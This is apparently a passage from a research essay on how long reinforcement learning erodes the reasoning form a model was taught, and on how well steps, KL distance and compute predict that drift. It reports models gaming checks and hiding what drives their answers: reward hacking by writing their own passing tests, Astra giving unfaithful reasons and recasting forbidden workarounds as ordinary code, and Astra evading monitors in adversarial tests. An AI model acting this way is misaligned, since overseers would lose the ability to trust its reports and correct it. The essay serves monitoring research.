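Controllability also measures a model's ability to depart from a form, which the model may never use. A highly controllable model might solve the pen problem with a plan and both calculations every time unless told otherwise. If it had stopped planning, the developer might even be able to restore the plan by asking for it. A model with low controllability is worse in that respect, because it would ignore the request.

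The drawback is that a plan written on request may have nothing to do with the answer. In an example from OpenAI, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It filled its chain of thought with sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then answered correctly. The example shows that the chain of thought can be entirely separate from the answer when the model doesn't need to reason in writing. It doesn't show that Astra could solve a hard problem this way, because the question required only recall.

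### What Astra leaves out of its reasoning

Monitorability tests give more direct evidence of a change in what models write by default. OpenAI tested Astra with Guan and colleagues' evaluations and some newer ones. A monitor that read only the chain of thought generally did worse with Astra than with Sol. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower in almost every test.

Most of the difference came from shorter reasoning. Astra often left out the evidence that the monitor needed, and it produced more empty or nearly empty chains. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, much of the difference disappeared.

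Comparing two models only on traces of similar length can hide a change in their reasoning. Suppose a monitor detects cheating in 80% of long traces and 30% of short ones, whichever model wrote them. If 80% of Sol's traces are long, the monitor catches 70% of its cheating. If only 40% of Astra's are long, it catches 50%. Matching by length removes this difference because it compares the models only where both wrote out their reasoning. But if Astra shortened its traces by omitting approved steps, that omission is the erosion a developer would want to detect.

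In a few tests, the difference remained in longer traces. One used health questions that came with a patient's opinion. The opinion changed how often Astra gave particular answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason. Like the detour in the pen problem, this reasoning is plausible but doesn't reveal what determined the answer. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as an ordinary way to organise the program, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing the rule. OpenAI does not regard this as necessarily deliberate concealment.

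A monitor that saw only actions and final outputs did better with Astra than with Sol. In two of the tests, this was because Astra's final answers more often mentioned the information that had influenced them. In another, it was because Astra was worse at hiding confidential data in a document. But a monitor that OpenAI gave everything, including the reasoning, generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

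OpenAI also ran adversarial tests. Astra evaded monitors more successfully than Sol, but it showed no sign that it could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

AISI's assessment of legibility was milder. Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5, and its reasoning contains more phrases with no clear meaning. People can still generally understand the reasoning, and AISI expects that some of the odd phrases would make sense in context. AISI tested only single exchanges, but it has preliminary evidence that the reasoning may become less readable later in longer tasks.

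The largest loss in Astra is therefore in how much it writes. Its language is still mostly legible, so the drift that worried Korbak and colleagues, and that the fourth view emphasises, is the smaller change. Astra may write less because it needs less text. AISI tested models on competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. Sol's success rate fell to half on problems that take people 3.6 minutes, and Astra's on problems that take them 30.9 minutes, although AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

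If the figures are roughly right, there are many problems that take perhaps 10 or 20 minutes on which Sol usually needed to write out its reasoning and Astra often doesn't. A taught plan would have become optional on all those problems. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports a compatible pattern in models of up to 14 billion parameters. On problems that required more steps than the models could do internally, larger models followed their written steps more consistently. When researchers altered a step, the larger models were more likely to continue from the altered version. On problems within a model's internal capacity, the written steps could be redundant. Larger models therefore don't necessarily rely less on their reasoning, but they need it on fewer problems as they improve.

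### Why Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI is still investigating why controllability rose. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain the rise. It found that controllability correlates with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Tomek Korbak, who is leading work on this question at OpenAI, has said the correlation is strong across a few generations of models. But a few generations provide very few data points, and almost any two abilities that improve over time would correlate across them.

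In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". He attributes this partly to better pretraining, which has made models much more capable without written reasoning. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. In addition, they now reason while conversing with people, interacting with other AI systems and using tools. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which makes the boundary between text they grade and text they leave alone less clear.

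Only the last of these is clearly about what happens during RL. If better pretraining were the main cause, a model might already be able to solve most problems without its plan when RL begins. A short run could remove the plan as easily as a long one, and the model's starting ability would matter more than the size of the run. The rise in controllability during Astra's RL suggests that pretraining isn't the whole explanation, although RL could also have improved the model's ability to work without text.

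The most heated dispute has been over architecture. In September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique in which a network processes the same text several times before it writes the next token. This allows the model to do more reasoning without writing it out. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research warned that developers could extend the technique until a model reasoned almost entirely inside the network. Pachocki responded that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had first called the report very bad news if true, but after Pachocki's response he said the architecture was less bad than he had assumed.

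The reply makes it unlikely that Astra does most of its reasoning out of sight, but it doesn't settle how much of the decline in monitorability comes from recurrent depth. The correlation that OpenAI found can't rule out recurrent depth as a cause, because extra computation before each token would also help a model work without text. OpenAI's stated confidence about architecture also concerns controllability, whereas the more obvious risk from recurrent depth is that the model writes less. Some critics argue that, given the trend in earlier models, the decline is too large for improved capability alone to explain. This is suggestive, but nobody has a reliable forecast to compare the decline against.

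Critics have proposed other causes. OpenAI might have graded some reasoning by accident, as developers have done before. Its statement rules out only significant direct pressure, and Pachocki's account includes a less direct kind. Critics also suggest that pretraining data now contains many descriptions of how companies monitor chains of thought. A model could learn from these what monitors look for. There is little public evidence for or against this.

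The remaining explanation is the amount of RL itself. The rise in controllability during training supports it, but two other findings count against it: OpenAI had found no overall decline in monitorability over its o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max runs, and OLMo's controllability fell with more RL. Astra's training may have passed a threshold that those runs did not reach, but it may equally have differed in its tasks or rewards.

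A comparison between Sol and Astra can't show whether more RL compute lowers monitorability, because too much else changed between them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the improvements in Astra's alignment ranged from the composition of its pretraining data to the grading of its RL. Any of these changes, or the new architecture, could have affected how much the model writes. Even if monitorability fell with every generation as RL compute rose, the compute might have had no effect.

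Checkpoints from Astra's training could narrow the possible causes. If the model already skipped steps when RL began, the main cause would have to be its pretraining, architecture or supervised examples. If it wrote out its steps at first and gradually stopped, RL was responsible. To separate the effect of the amount of RL from that of its content, a developer would also have to train copies of the same model on the same mixture of tasks and rewards, varying only the length of training.

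## Which measure predicts drift best: steps, distance or compute

Even if a developer trained several copies of one model on the same tasks and rewards for different lengths of time, the longer runs would take more steps, use more compute and probably end further from the supervised model. The comparison therefore couldn't show which of the three best predicts drift. These quantities vary more independently across published long runs, but the teams tracked task scores, not how closely the reasoning kept to the form it was taught.

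### What NVIDIA's long runs measured

ProRL (prolonged RL) is NVIDIA's series of very long runs on a small model, described in *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025). The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned long chains of thought from examples generated by DeepSeek-R1. The team trained it on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours.

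NVIDIA's researchers set the KL coefficient to 0.0001, a tenth of R1's, and found that a small penalty kept training stable and slowed the fall in entropy. Other teams had dropped the penalty, arguing that reasoning models naturally move away from their starting point. NVIDIA's researchers replied that this applies mostly to base models, whereas their starting model already wrote coherent reasoning.

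Outsiders can't be sure how many steps the training took. *Scaling Up RL* refers to stable training over "hundreds of thousands of steps", but *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lists 2,450 steps for the first version of ProRL, whose settings match those in *Scaling Up RL*. Each step contained four gradient updates, which gives a total of only 9,800 updates.

During training, the team monitored KL distance from the current reference policy, entropy, response length and scores on held-out problems. None of these measures whether the model still wrote the steps it had learned from its examples. The closest result concerns answer format. The starting model failed many easy puzzles because it put its answers in a box, as is usual in mathematics, even when the puzzle required a pair of tags. After RL it did well on them. RL had evidently replaced a habit that lowered reward, but this doesn't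 show what happens to habits that don't lower it.

Response length is a crude clue to form, and it did not follow the step count in two long runs from the same starting model. He et al. trained the model on mathematics alone for 4,380 steps, with no KL penalty. Its traces shrank from 7,000 or 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 by step 1,000 and stayed there, while scores kept rising. In NVIDIA's run, length fell, rose, and later jumped when the model began repeating itself. It fell again after the team penalised answers that never ended, and rose when they sampled more traces per question. The two runs also used different tasks, so the comparison isn't clean.

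### What a reset does to distance

NVIDIA's team found that the KL term could come to dominate the training objective as the model moved away from the reference policy, leaving little room for further learning. They therefore replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model several times and cleared the optimiser's state (the running averages of past gradients that help set the size and direction of each update). They did this mainly when held-out scores fell or stopped improving.

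A reset returns the KL reading to zero without changing the model. Bell curves show how much distance this can hide. Suppose a model's behaviour follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and training moves only its centre. The KL distance between two such curves is half the square of the gap between their centres:

KL = (μ₁ − μ₀)² / 2

A stage that moves the centre by 1 therefore measures 0.5 nats. After ten such stages in the same direction, the centre has moved by 10 and the model is 50 nats from its start, although each stage measured only 0.5. If each stage goes in a random direction, the squares of the moves add up on average, so the expected distance is only 5 nats. If the stages can go in only two opposite directions, chosen at random, the model ends where it began about a quarter of the time.

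A run of 10,400 steps that resets its KL reference every 400 steps has 26 stages. With a KL of 0.5 nats in each stage, the model could end up 338 nats from its start if every stage moved it in the same direction, or about 13 nats on average if the directions were random. A small KL after a reset is therefore a poor measure of distance from the supervised model.

Steady pressure from a reward produces the first pattern. In the earlier example where planned traces earn 0.01 less reward, their share falls from 90% to 87.5% and stops there when the KL coefficient is 0.04. After a reset, it falls again to 84.5%, and after ten stages it is 42%. No single stage moves the model more than 0.008 nats from where that stage began, but after all ten the model is 0.69 nats from its supervised form.

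*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with keeping the reference fixed and shrinking the coefficient at each stage, on a schedule that gave both methods the same optimum at every stage. Resets still gave better results, apparently because they held the model near the good region it had found in the previous stage. This helps performance, but it ties the model to its latest version rather than to the form it was originally taught.

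The order of the two models in the KL formula also matters. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model until its score on a competition test peaked, then continued training with that checkpoint as the reference. KL penalty coefficients up to 0.1 only delayed a decline in the score, while a coefficient of 1 prevented both decline and improvement. After 100 further steps, stronger penalties had greatly reduced KL(π ‖ π_ref), which they penalize, but had much less effect on KL(π_ref ‖ π), which rises when a model stops producing what the reference produced.

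KL divergence in its usual order, KL(RL‖supervised), barely distinguishes a model that seldom plans from one that has practically lost the ability to. If 90% of traces contained a plan before RL, this measure never exceeds 2.3 nats, however rare plans become. The swapped order, KL(supervised‖RL), gives 3.8 nats when 1% of traces still have a plan and 8.0 when only 0.01% do.

### Distance as a predictor of what a model loses

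The best evidence for distance as a predictor comes from research on forgetting. In a toy experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different models could succeed equally well.

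Across supervised and RL runs, KL(π₀ ‖ π), measured on the new digit task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. KL(π ‖ π₀), the usual order, explained 93%. Changes in the network's weights explained between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in its internal activations explained a little over half. In language models, KL(π₀ ‖ π) explained 71%.

They also tested whether distance caused the forgetting, by working out which set of correct labels would keep the classifier closest to its start and using that set for supervised training. This classifier forgot even less than the one trained with RL. The training method therefore seemed to affect forgetting mainly through how far it moved the classifier.

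Later results are weaker. *Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of 0.52 between the same KL and losses on other tasks, so the KL accounts for about 27% of the variation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) taught two language models new facts. Larger distances went with more forgetting on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on a dataset of biomedical questions. Each combination of model and task had only six runs, so either result could be partly due to chance.

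*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) provides evidence closer to the loss of a taught behaviour. Its models learned safe behaviour through RL and were then trained further on grade-school mathematics. Their safety and helpfulness scores fell as distance grew, in models of several sizes.

Even so, the result may not carry over to reasoning form. A mathematics run seldom exercises a model's knowledge of common sense, for example, so any loss of that knowledge is a side effect of the model's movement. But the reward acts directly on whether a trace contains a plan. Two runs could move equally far, yet one could make plans more common and the other less common, if planning helps on one set of problems and hurts on the other. Shenfeld and colleagues' RL runs also forgot very little, so the relationship probably depends heavily on the supervised runs, and they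 say that its behaviour at frontier scale is unknown.

The size of the distance also depends on whether it is measured per token or per trace. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the KL distance over a whole trace of fixed length equals the average distance per token times the number of tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, the distance from the starting model is 5 nats over a 500-token trace and 40 nats over a 4,000-token trace. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) similarly points out that modest differences per token add up to a large total over the long traces of reasoning models.

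Distance per trace depends on the trace's length, which makes it hard to apply a threshold from one study to another. The overoptimization curves of Gao and colleagues, for instance, came from answers much shorter than a modern reasoning trace. The dependence on length can also hide erosion. If a model drops half of its reasoning steps and the distance per token stays the same, the distance per trace halves.

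### What compute predicts

Compute predicts task performance well. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on a study of how performance grows with RL compute, and fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half of the gain has been reached, and B sets how steep the curve is. The pass rate was measured every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000. For Llama-4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the pass rate up to 45,000.

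With B = 1, a run reaches half of its possible gain at C_mid, 75% at three times that compute and 90% at nine times. Doubling the compute from nine to 18 times C_mid adds less than five percentage points. Most of a very long run therefore takes place while the pass rate is almost flat, but the reasoning could still be changing. The curve fits only task performance, so it can't show whether drift also levels off.

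The same amount of compute can also produce different amounts of learning. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Wang and colleagues note that Scout matched the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. GPU-hours therefore can't be compared across recipes or models even to predict performance, and there is less reason to trust them to predict changes in the form of reasoning.

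How a developer uses the compute also matters. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training a ProRL model whose scores had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. It compared two runs on the same hardware, one that kept 16 traces per question and one that used 512.

| Traces per question | Extra steps | Hours | Mathematics score | Code score | Puzzle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
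| 16 | 535 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 107 | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 191 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With 512 traces, the model gained more from a fifth of the steps and in less time. The gains are small, but they show that steps and compute can rank runs in opposite orders. Steps were also not equivalent between the two runs, because Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. The second method used eight times as many traces per step, so its learning rate would be about 2.8 times as high.

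They did not score the form of the reasoning, but extra traces per question could speed up its erosion on hard problems even if the number of steps stayed the same. In the earlier example of a hard problem, where the taught plan almost never works, 91% of groups of 16 traces contain no right answer, so the model learns nothing from them. With groups of 512, that falls to about 5%. The model would then learn from the problem nearly every time it came up, and most of the right answers would come from traces without a plan.

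Published compute figures can be too high if they assume that every trace fills the context window, as the estimates by He and colleagues seem to. They put ProRL's second version at 280 billion tokens, or 680 billion once the 191 steps with 512 traces are included, which would mean those steps used more tokens than the thousands before them. For their own run, they list 140 billion tokens, which matches 4,380 steps with 256 questions, 8 traces per question and 16,000 tokens per trace. Since the traces were mostly between 4,000 and 5,000 tokens long, the real total was probably nearer 40 billion.

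### If RL only reweights existing reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether long RL teaches a model new ways to reason or only makes some existing ones more common. The answer affects how useful distance is as a warning of drift.

Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* that the usual KL penalty keeps a model within what its reference can already produce. In the formula for the ideal optimum, a trace that starts with zero probability stays at zero, but real models seldom give a trace exactly zero probability. On competition problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model failed in all 1,024 attempts, ordinary GRPO with that penalty still reached a 25% success rate with the same number of attempts.

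*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the strategies a 14-billion-parameter model used to solve problems before and after 200 steps of RL on mathematics. Both versions attempted 240 questions 16 times each, and another language model grouped the solutions by their main strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits reweighting. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question.

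That second figure is weak evidence of new reasoning, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time. The study also began with a base model, so it measured changes in strategy, not the loss of a form taught by supervised training. Still, it shows that the mix of strategies can change noticeably in as few as 200 steps.

If RL mostly reweights forms the supervised model already uses, a developer can sample that model before training, find the traces that skip the plan, and compare their success rate with the rest. This would forecast the direction of drift, which neither steps nor compute can do. If RL instead finds forms that were almost absent, distance becomes more sensitive to drift. Moving half of all traces to a form that began at one in a million requires a distance of at least 6.2 nats. Moving from 90% planned traces to 50%,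 with the rest in a form the model already used, requires only 0.51.

Cheng and colleagues also show in a simplified model that a change in strategy on training problems spreads more to other problems that the network represents in a similar way. A distance measured only on hard training problems could therefore misjudge how much the model has changed on easy ones.

### How the three measures compare

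| Measure | Separates useful from surplus change? | Compares across models? | Can outsiders observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | No | No: batch size and learning rate differ | Often, from published reports |
| Distance | Partly: the minimum needed for success is −ln p, but the rest may be harmless rewording | Only with the same zero point, order, unit and prompts | Only with access to both models |
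| Compute | No: it includes traces that taught the model nothing | Poorly: model size and recipe change what it buys | Roughly, for some models |

On this evidence, distance from the original supervised model is the best predictor of drift among the three. Steps and compute can cause drift only by moving the model. However, Pinsker's inequality implies that distance is better for ruling out erosion than for predicting it. Steps and compute may still improve the prediction, because they affect which problems the model learns from.

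Outsiders could already use open models to test which measure predicts drift best. NVIDIA and He et al. each released a model trained from the same public model. Anyone with modest hardware could measure how far each has moved from that starting model and how much of the original reasoning style remains. The result would be suggestive at best, because the two training runs differ in tasks, penalties and resets as well as length.

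### An experiment that would separate them

For a cleaner test, researchers would start from one model that had learned to state a plan and follow it. They would train copies of it on the same problems with the same outcome reward, changing one measure at a time and holding the other two fixed.

| Comparison | Held fixed | How to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Different distance | Steps and compute | Use two learning rates |
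| Different steps | Distance and compute | Compare 1,000 steps of 64 traces per question with 4,000 steps of 16, and tune the learning rate so that both end equally far from the start |
| Different compute | Steps and distance | Compare 64 traces per question with 16 over 1,000 steps, and tune the learning rate in the same way |

If how often the model kept its plan differed only in the first comparison, distance would be the best predictor. A difference in the second would suggest steps, and a difference in the third would suggest compute. Trace length would need to be monitored, because a run whose traces grew longer would use more compute than planned.

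These runs should have no KL penalty, since a penalty also changes which traces the model tends to produce. Khatri and colleagues trained for thousands of steps without one, as did He and colleagues. That may not work for very large models. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied RL to a trillion-parameter model, and removing the penalty made the run fail as the training and sampling software came to compute different probabilities for the model. A few extra runs with a penalty would show whether it protects the plan or only stops the model earlier on the same curve, as Gao and colleagues found for answer quality.

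Another useful control would be to shuffle the rewards within each group, so that the model moved without learning anything about the task. If the plan remained in that run but disappeared in an ordinary run that had moved equally far, movement alone could not explain its disappearance.

The researchers would measure distance from a frozen copy of the supervised model throughout, in both directions, per token and per trace. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) used a frozen supervised model to judge how novel a trace was, because a moving reference would have drifted along with the model. It scored each trace by its most surprising tokens rather than by the average. That could suit a study of form, since the decision to skip a step may show up in only a few tokens out of thousands.

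At each checkpoint, the researchers would score form adherence, including whether the operations match the plan. To find plans that no longer affect the answer, they would alter one planned step and see whether the answer changed. They would use both easy and hard problems, and repeat the same questions at every checkpoint, because a net change doesn't show how many cases changed in each direction. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* reports a net rise of 97 mismatches between reasoning and answer in 10,000 cases, which came from 229 new mismatches and 132 that were corrected.

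With 10,000 traces per checkpoint, chance error in a 90% plan rate is about 0.3 percentage points, small enough for a slow decline to be detectable. Each run would also need to be repeated with several random seeds, since Yan and Hewitt found that the seed alone could determine whether a model kept its detailed reasoning.

The experiment would take a manageable amount of compute. The three comparisons need four different runs, because one run of 1,000 steps with 64 traces per question can serve in all of them. With 64 questions per step and three seeds, that comes to about 40 million traces. At the speed of He and colleagues' training, a model of 1.5 billion parameters would need roughly 50,000 GPU-hours, an eighth of what Khatri and colleagues used. Repeating the experiment with a larger model would show whether that model loses more of its taught form over the same distance.

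## Whether erosion is gradual or abrupt

Researchers who scored form at every checkpoint of such an experiment would also see whether a taught plan disappears gradually or abruptly. A developer has time to notice and intervene when the plan fades over thousands of steps, but learns of a loss between two checkpoints only afterwards, or not at all if task scores keep rising.

### Four shapes of drift

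A drift curve plots some measure of the reasoning against training steps. In steady drift, the model loses its supervised form at a roughly constant rate. When drift levels off, most of the loss comes early in training. In an S-shaped curve, the loss starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again once little of the form remains. In a sudden break, the form holds until a few updates remove most of it.

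These invented checkpoints show the share of traces that follow the taught plan:

| Shape | Step 0 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 99% | 91% | 83% | 75% | 67% | 59% |
| Levelling off | 99% | 79% | 69% | 64% | 62% | 60% |
| S-shaped | 99% | 93% | 64% | 20% | 3% | under 1% |
| Sudden break | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 12% | 12% |

At step 200, the S-shaped run looks healthier than the steady one, yet it ends with almost no plans at all.

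### How constant pressure can look abrupt

Erosion can follow an S-shaped curve even when the pressure behind it is constant. Suppose a model has two ways of reasoning, an approved form with a plan and an unapproved form without one. Let p be the share of traces in the unapproved form, and Δ the success gap, or how much more often that form succeeds than the approved one. The replicator equation, from evolutionary game theory, describes how the shares of the two forms change.

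1. The unapproved form beats the average trace by (1 − p)Δ, because the average already includes it.
2. Its share grows in proportion to its current size and to this lead. Each step therefore raises p by η · p(1 − p) · Δ, where η sets the speed of learning.
3. Dividing by p(1 − p) turns this into a change in the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which rise by ηΔ at every step.

The log-odds climb in a straight line while the share itself follows an S. As an illustration, suppose ηΔ is 0.01 and the unapproved form starts at 1%:

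| Step | Share in the unapproved form |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7% |
| 240 | 10% |
| 460 | 50% |
| 679 | 90% |

These figures are calculated from the equation, not measured in a real run. A developer who stopped at step 100 would see almost no change, because 97% of traces would still have a plan. At step 460, the share of traces without a plan is growing 25 times as fast as at the start, under the same pressure. Each tenfold reduction in their starting share only delays the takeover by about 230 steps.

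Real updates can look more abrupt than this. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that the replicator equation corresponds to natural gradient ascent, which corrects each update for how far it moves the output probabilities. Under plain gradient ascent, a rare form spreads more slowly at first. If we set the learning rate so that the unapproved form still reaches 90% at step 679, it is at only 1.2% at step 100 and reaches 10% at about step 531. It then goes from 10% to 90% in about 150 steps, compared with 440 under the replicator equation.

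The curve flattens if the approved form improves and closes the gap. With the numbers in the table, the unapproved form would level off at about 43% of traces if the gap halved every 300 steps, and would never pass about 4% if it halved every 100. If instead the unapproved form improves with practice, the gap widens and the curve gets steeper.

Chance can eliminate a form of reasoning even when the alternatives are no better. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) simulated equally good strategies under GRPO. With batches of 16, one strategy had taken over after a median of about 4,700 steps, but with batches of 64, none had done so by step 5,000. This type of drift moves randomly and has no characteristic shape over time.

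### Competing forms in real runs

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on competing forms. The team pretrained small models on solved mathematics problems in three recognisable formats, two in code and one in prose, then used RL that rewarded only correct answers. A model with 150 million parameters moved almost entirely to one code format during its first pass through the training questions, when its accuracy also rose most.

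This measures form adherence, though the models had learned the formats in pretraining rather than from examples of an approved layout. The speed is unsurprising because the winning formats were often already common. In one run, the winning format started at 28% of outputs and its main competitor at 62%. In the replicator illustration, a form that starts at 28% needs only 314 steps to reach 90%.

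Contrary to the simple model, the success gap at the start doesn't always predict which format will take over. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the rival format in pretraining, the starting mix of outputs was similar and the first format was still more accurate, but the rival took over and accuracy ended up lower as a result. With a KL coefficient ten times higher, some outputs stayed in a losing format, so a penalty can make a format's decline level off before it disappears.

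Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a loophole without doing the task, provides more detailed curves. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 RL runs on coding problems with such loopholes. In one set-up, a model could write its own test function and pass that. The paper defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled programs were hacks. Onset varied between repeats of the same recipe, and a model that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach onset. Sampling more programs per question made onset earlier, as expected if a rare behaviour has to appear before RL can reward it.

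In *Countdown-Code* (2026), several models that had seen some hacks during fine-tuning learned the exploit within 100 RL steps, and their hacking rose from almost none to peaks of 80% to 90%. Even a rise this fast needn't be an abrupt break, since constant pressure about six times as strong as in the illustration would take a behaviour from 1% to 85% in 100 steps. Hacking also tends to increase reward far more than skipping a plan would, so a taught plan would probably fade more slowly. These studies measured the models' behaviour rather than their reasoning.

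The frequency of individual words is a third kind of evidence. R1-Zero's late burst of "wait" looks abrupt, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that R1-Zero's base model already wrote "wait" and "Aha" before any RL. The burst could therefore have come from a rare habit that had been growing for thousands of steps.

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked the same word through several open models. In one RL run on OLMo-3, its frequency rose from 4.9 to 17.0 occurrences per 1,000 tokens by step 1,900 and then fell to 12.4, a pattern that matches none of the four shapes. In 17 of 18 runs from base models that lacked the word, RL raised accuracy without making the word common. Their own GRPO recipe erased the word from a model that had learned it through fine-tuning. This result concerns a single word rather than a plan, but it is a rare case in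 which RL completely removed a habit that a model had learned from examples.

### Sudden failures in long runs and larger models

In NVIDIA's long runs, the model's score on Codeforces programming problems fell suddenly and sharply when the team extended the first stage of training with unchanged settings. At other times, scores stopped improving while the KL distance from the reference policy spiked. The team's resets restored stable training.

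The Codeforces drop is training collapse, and the KL spikes are signs of a similar instability. *Scaling Up RL* reports no measure of reasoning form, so neither the drop nor the spikes are evidence of erosion. Collapse is easier to deal with than erosion because developers can see the scores fall and return to an earlier checkpoint.

Worry about abrupt change predates reasoning models. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood-glucose control, and in an Atari game. With five of the proxies, more capable agents did worse on the true objective. With four of those five, the true reward fell sharply at a particular model size, a drop they called a phase transition.

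In one traffic task, the aim was to keep commutes short, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge from a slip road, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which kept traffic on the main road fast but meant the car never reached its destination.

Each point on those curves is a separately trained agent, so the breaks appeared as network size increased, not as a single run continued. Pan and colleagues varied the number of training steps only in the Atari game, where the true reward tracked the proxy at first and later fell. The agents wrote no reasoning, so the study can't show what would happen to a taught plan. It does show that a large model may settle on a strategy that smaller models showed no sign of.

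Later studies have tracked reward hacking within single language-model training runs, and they don't point to instantaneous breaks. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the behaviour as emerging gradually. It estimates each onset using 12 pairs of thresholds and reports the range from the earliest training step to the latest. The timing differed substantially between types of hack.

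Most of the other drift curves are also smooth. Gold scores rose and fell smoothly under overoptimization, entropy and average monitorability mostly levelled off, and language consistency in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model gradually declined. The main exceptions are the fall in monitorability midway through the Codex Max run, which has no published explanation, and the small Llama model's switch from Ukrainian to English within about 150 steps.

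The Llama switch came with a jump in accuracy, so the gap in success was evidently large, and a large gap would produce a steep S-shaped curve without any break. In OpenAI's experiment with obscure reasoning, the shape of the curve depended on the measure, since reasoning length levelled off while monitorability kept falling.

### How measurement creates or hides jumps

Whether a curve looks abrupt depends partly on how researchers score it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, examined claims that some abilities appear suddenly as language models get larger. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed cases came from two all-or-nothing metrics. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability q, the whole answer is right with probability of about q^L, so a smooth rise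 in q can look like a jump in whole-answer accuracy. When they rescored the same arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps disappeared.

The same thing can happen when a checker passes or fails a trace for its form. Suppose a taught plan has ten steps and the model gradually omits more of them, each independently of the others. A strict checker requires all ten, and a lenient one requires at least five:

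| Average share of steps written | Traces that pass the strict checker | Traces that pass the lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 35% | 100% |
| 80% | 11% | 99% |
| 70% | 3% | 95% |
| 60% | under 1% | 83% |
| 50% | under 1% | 62% |
| 40% | under 1% | 37% |

The model loses its reasoning steps steadily, but neither score shows this. The strict score drops sharply almost at once, while the lenient one barely moves until the model has lost more than a quarter of its steps.

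Some researchers doubt that smooth metrics settle the matter. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that some of these metrics measure the wrong thing. In a multiple-choice test, for instance, the probability of the right option can rise without the model getting any better at telling it from the wrong ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks such as modular arithmetic on which the argument about metrics falters. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the dispute concerns what a metric means for mastery of the task as well as its mathematical form.

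All of this concerns model size, but the last point also applies to erosion. If a reviewer needs every step of a plan to check it, a trace with nine of the ten steps may be useless, and the sharp drop in the strict score is a real loss. If the reviewer can fill in a missing step, the share of steps present is the better measure. Researchers could report both, since both can be computed from the same traces.

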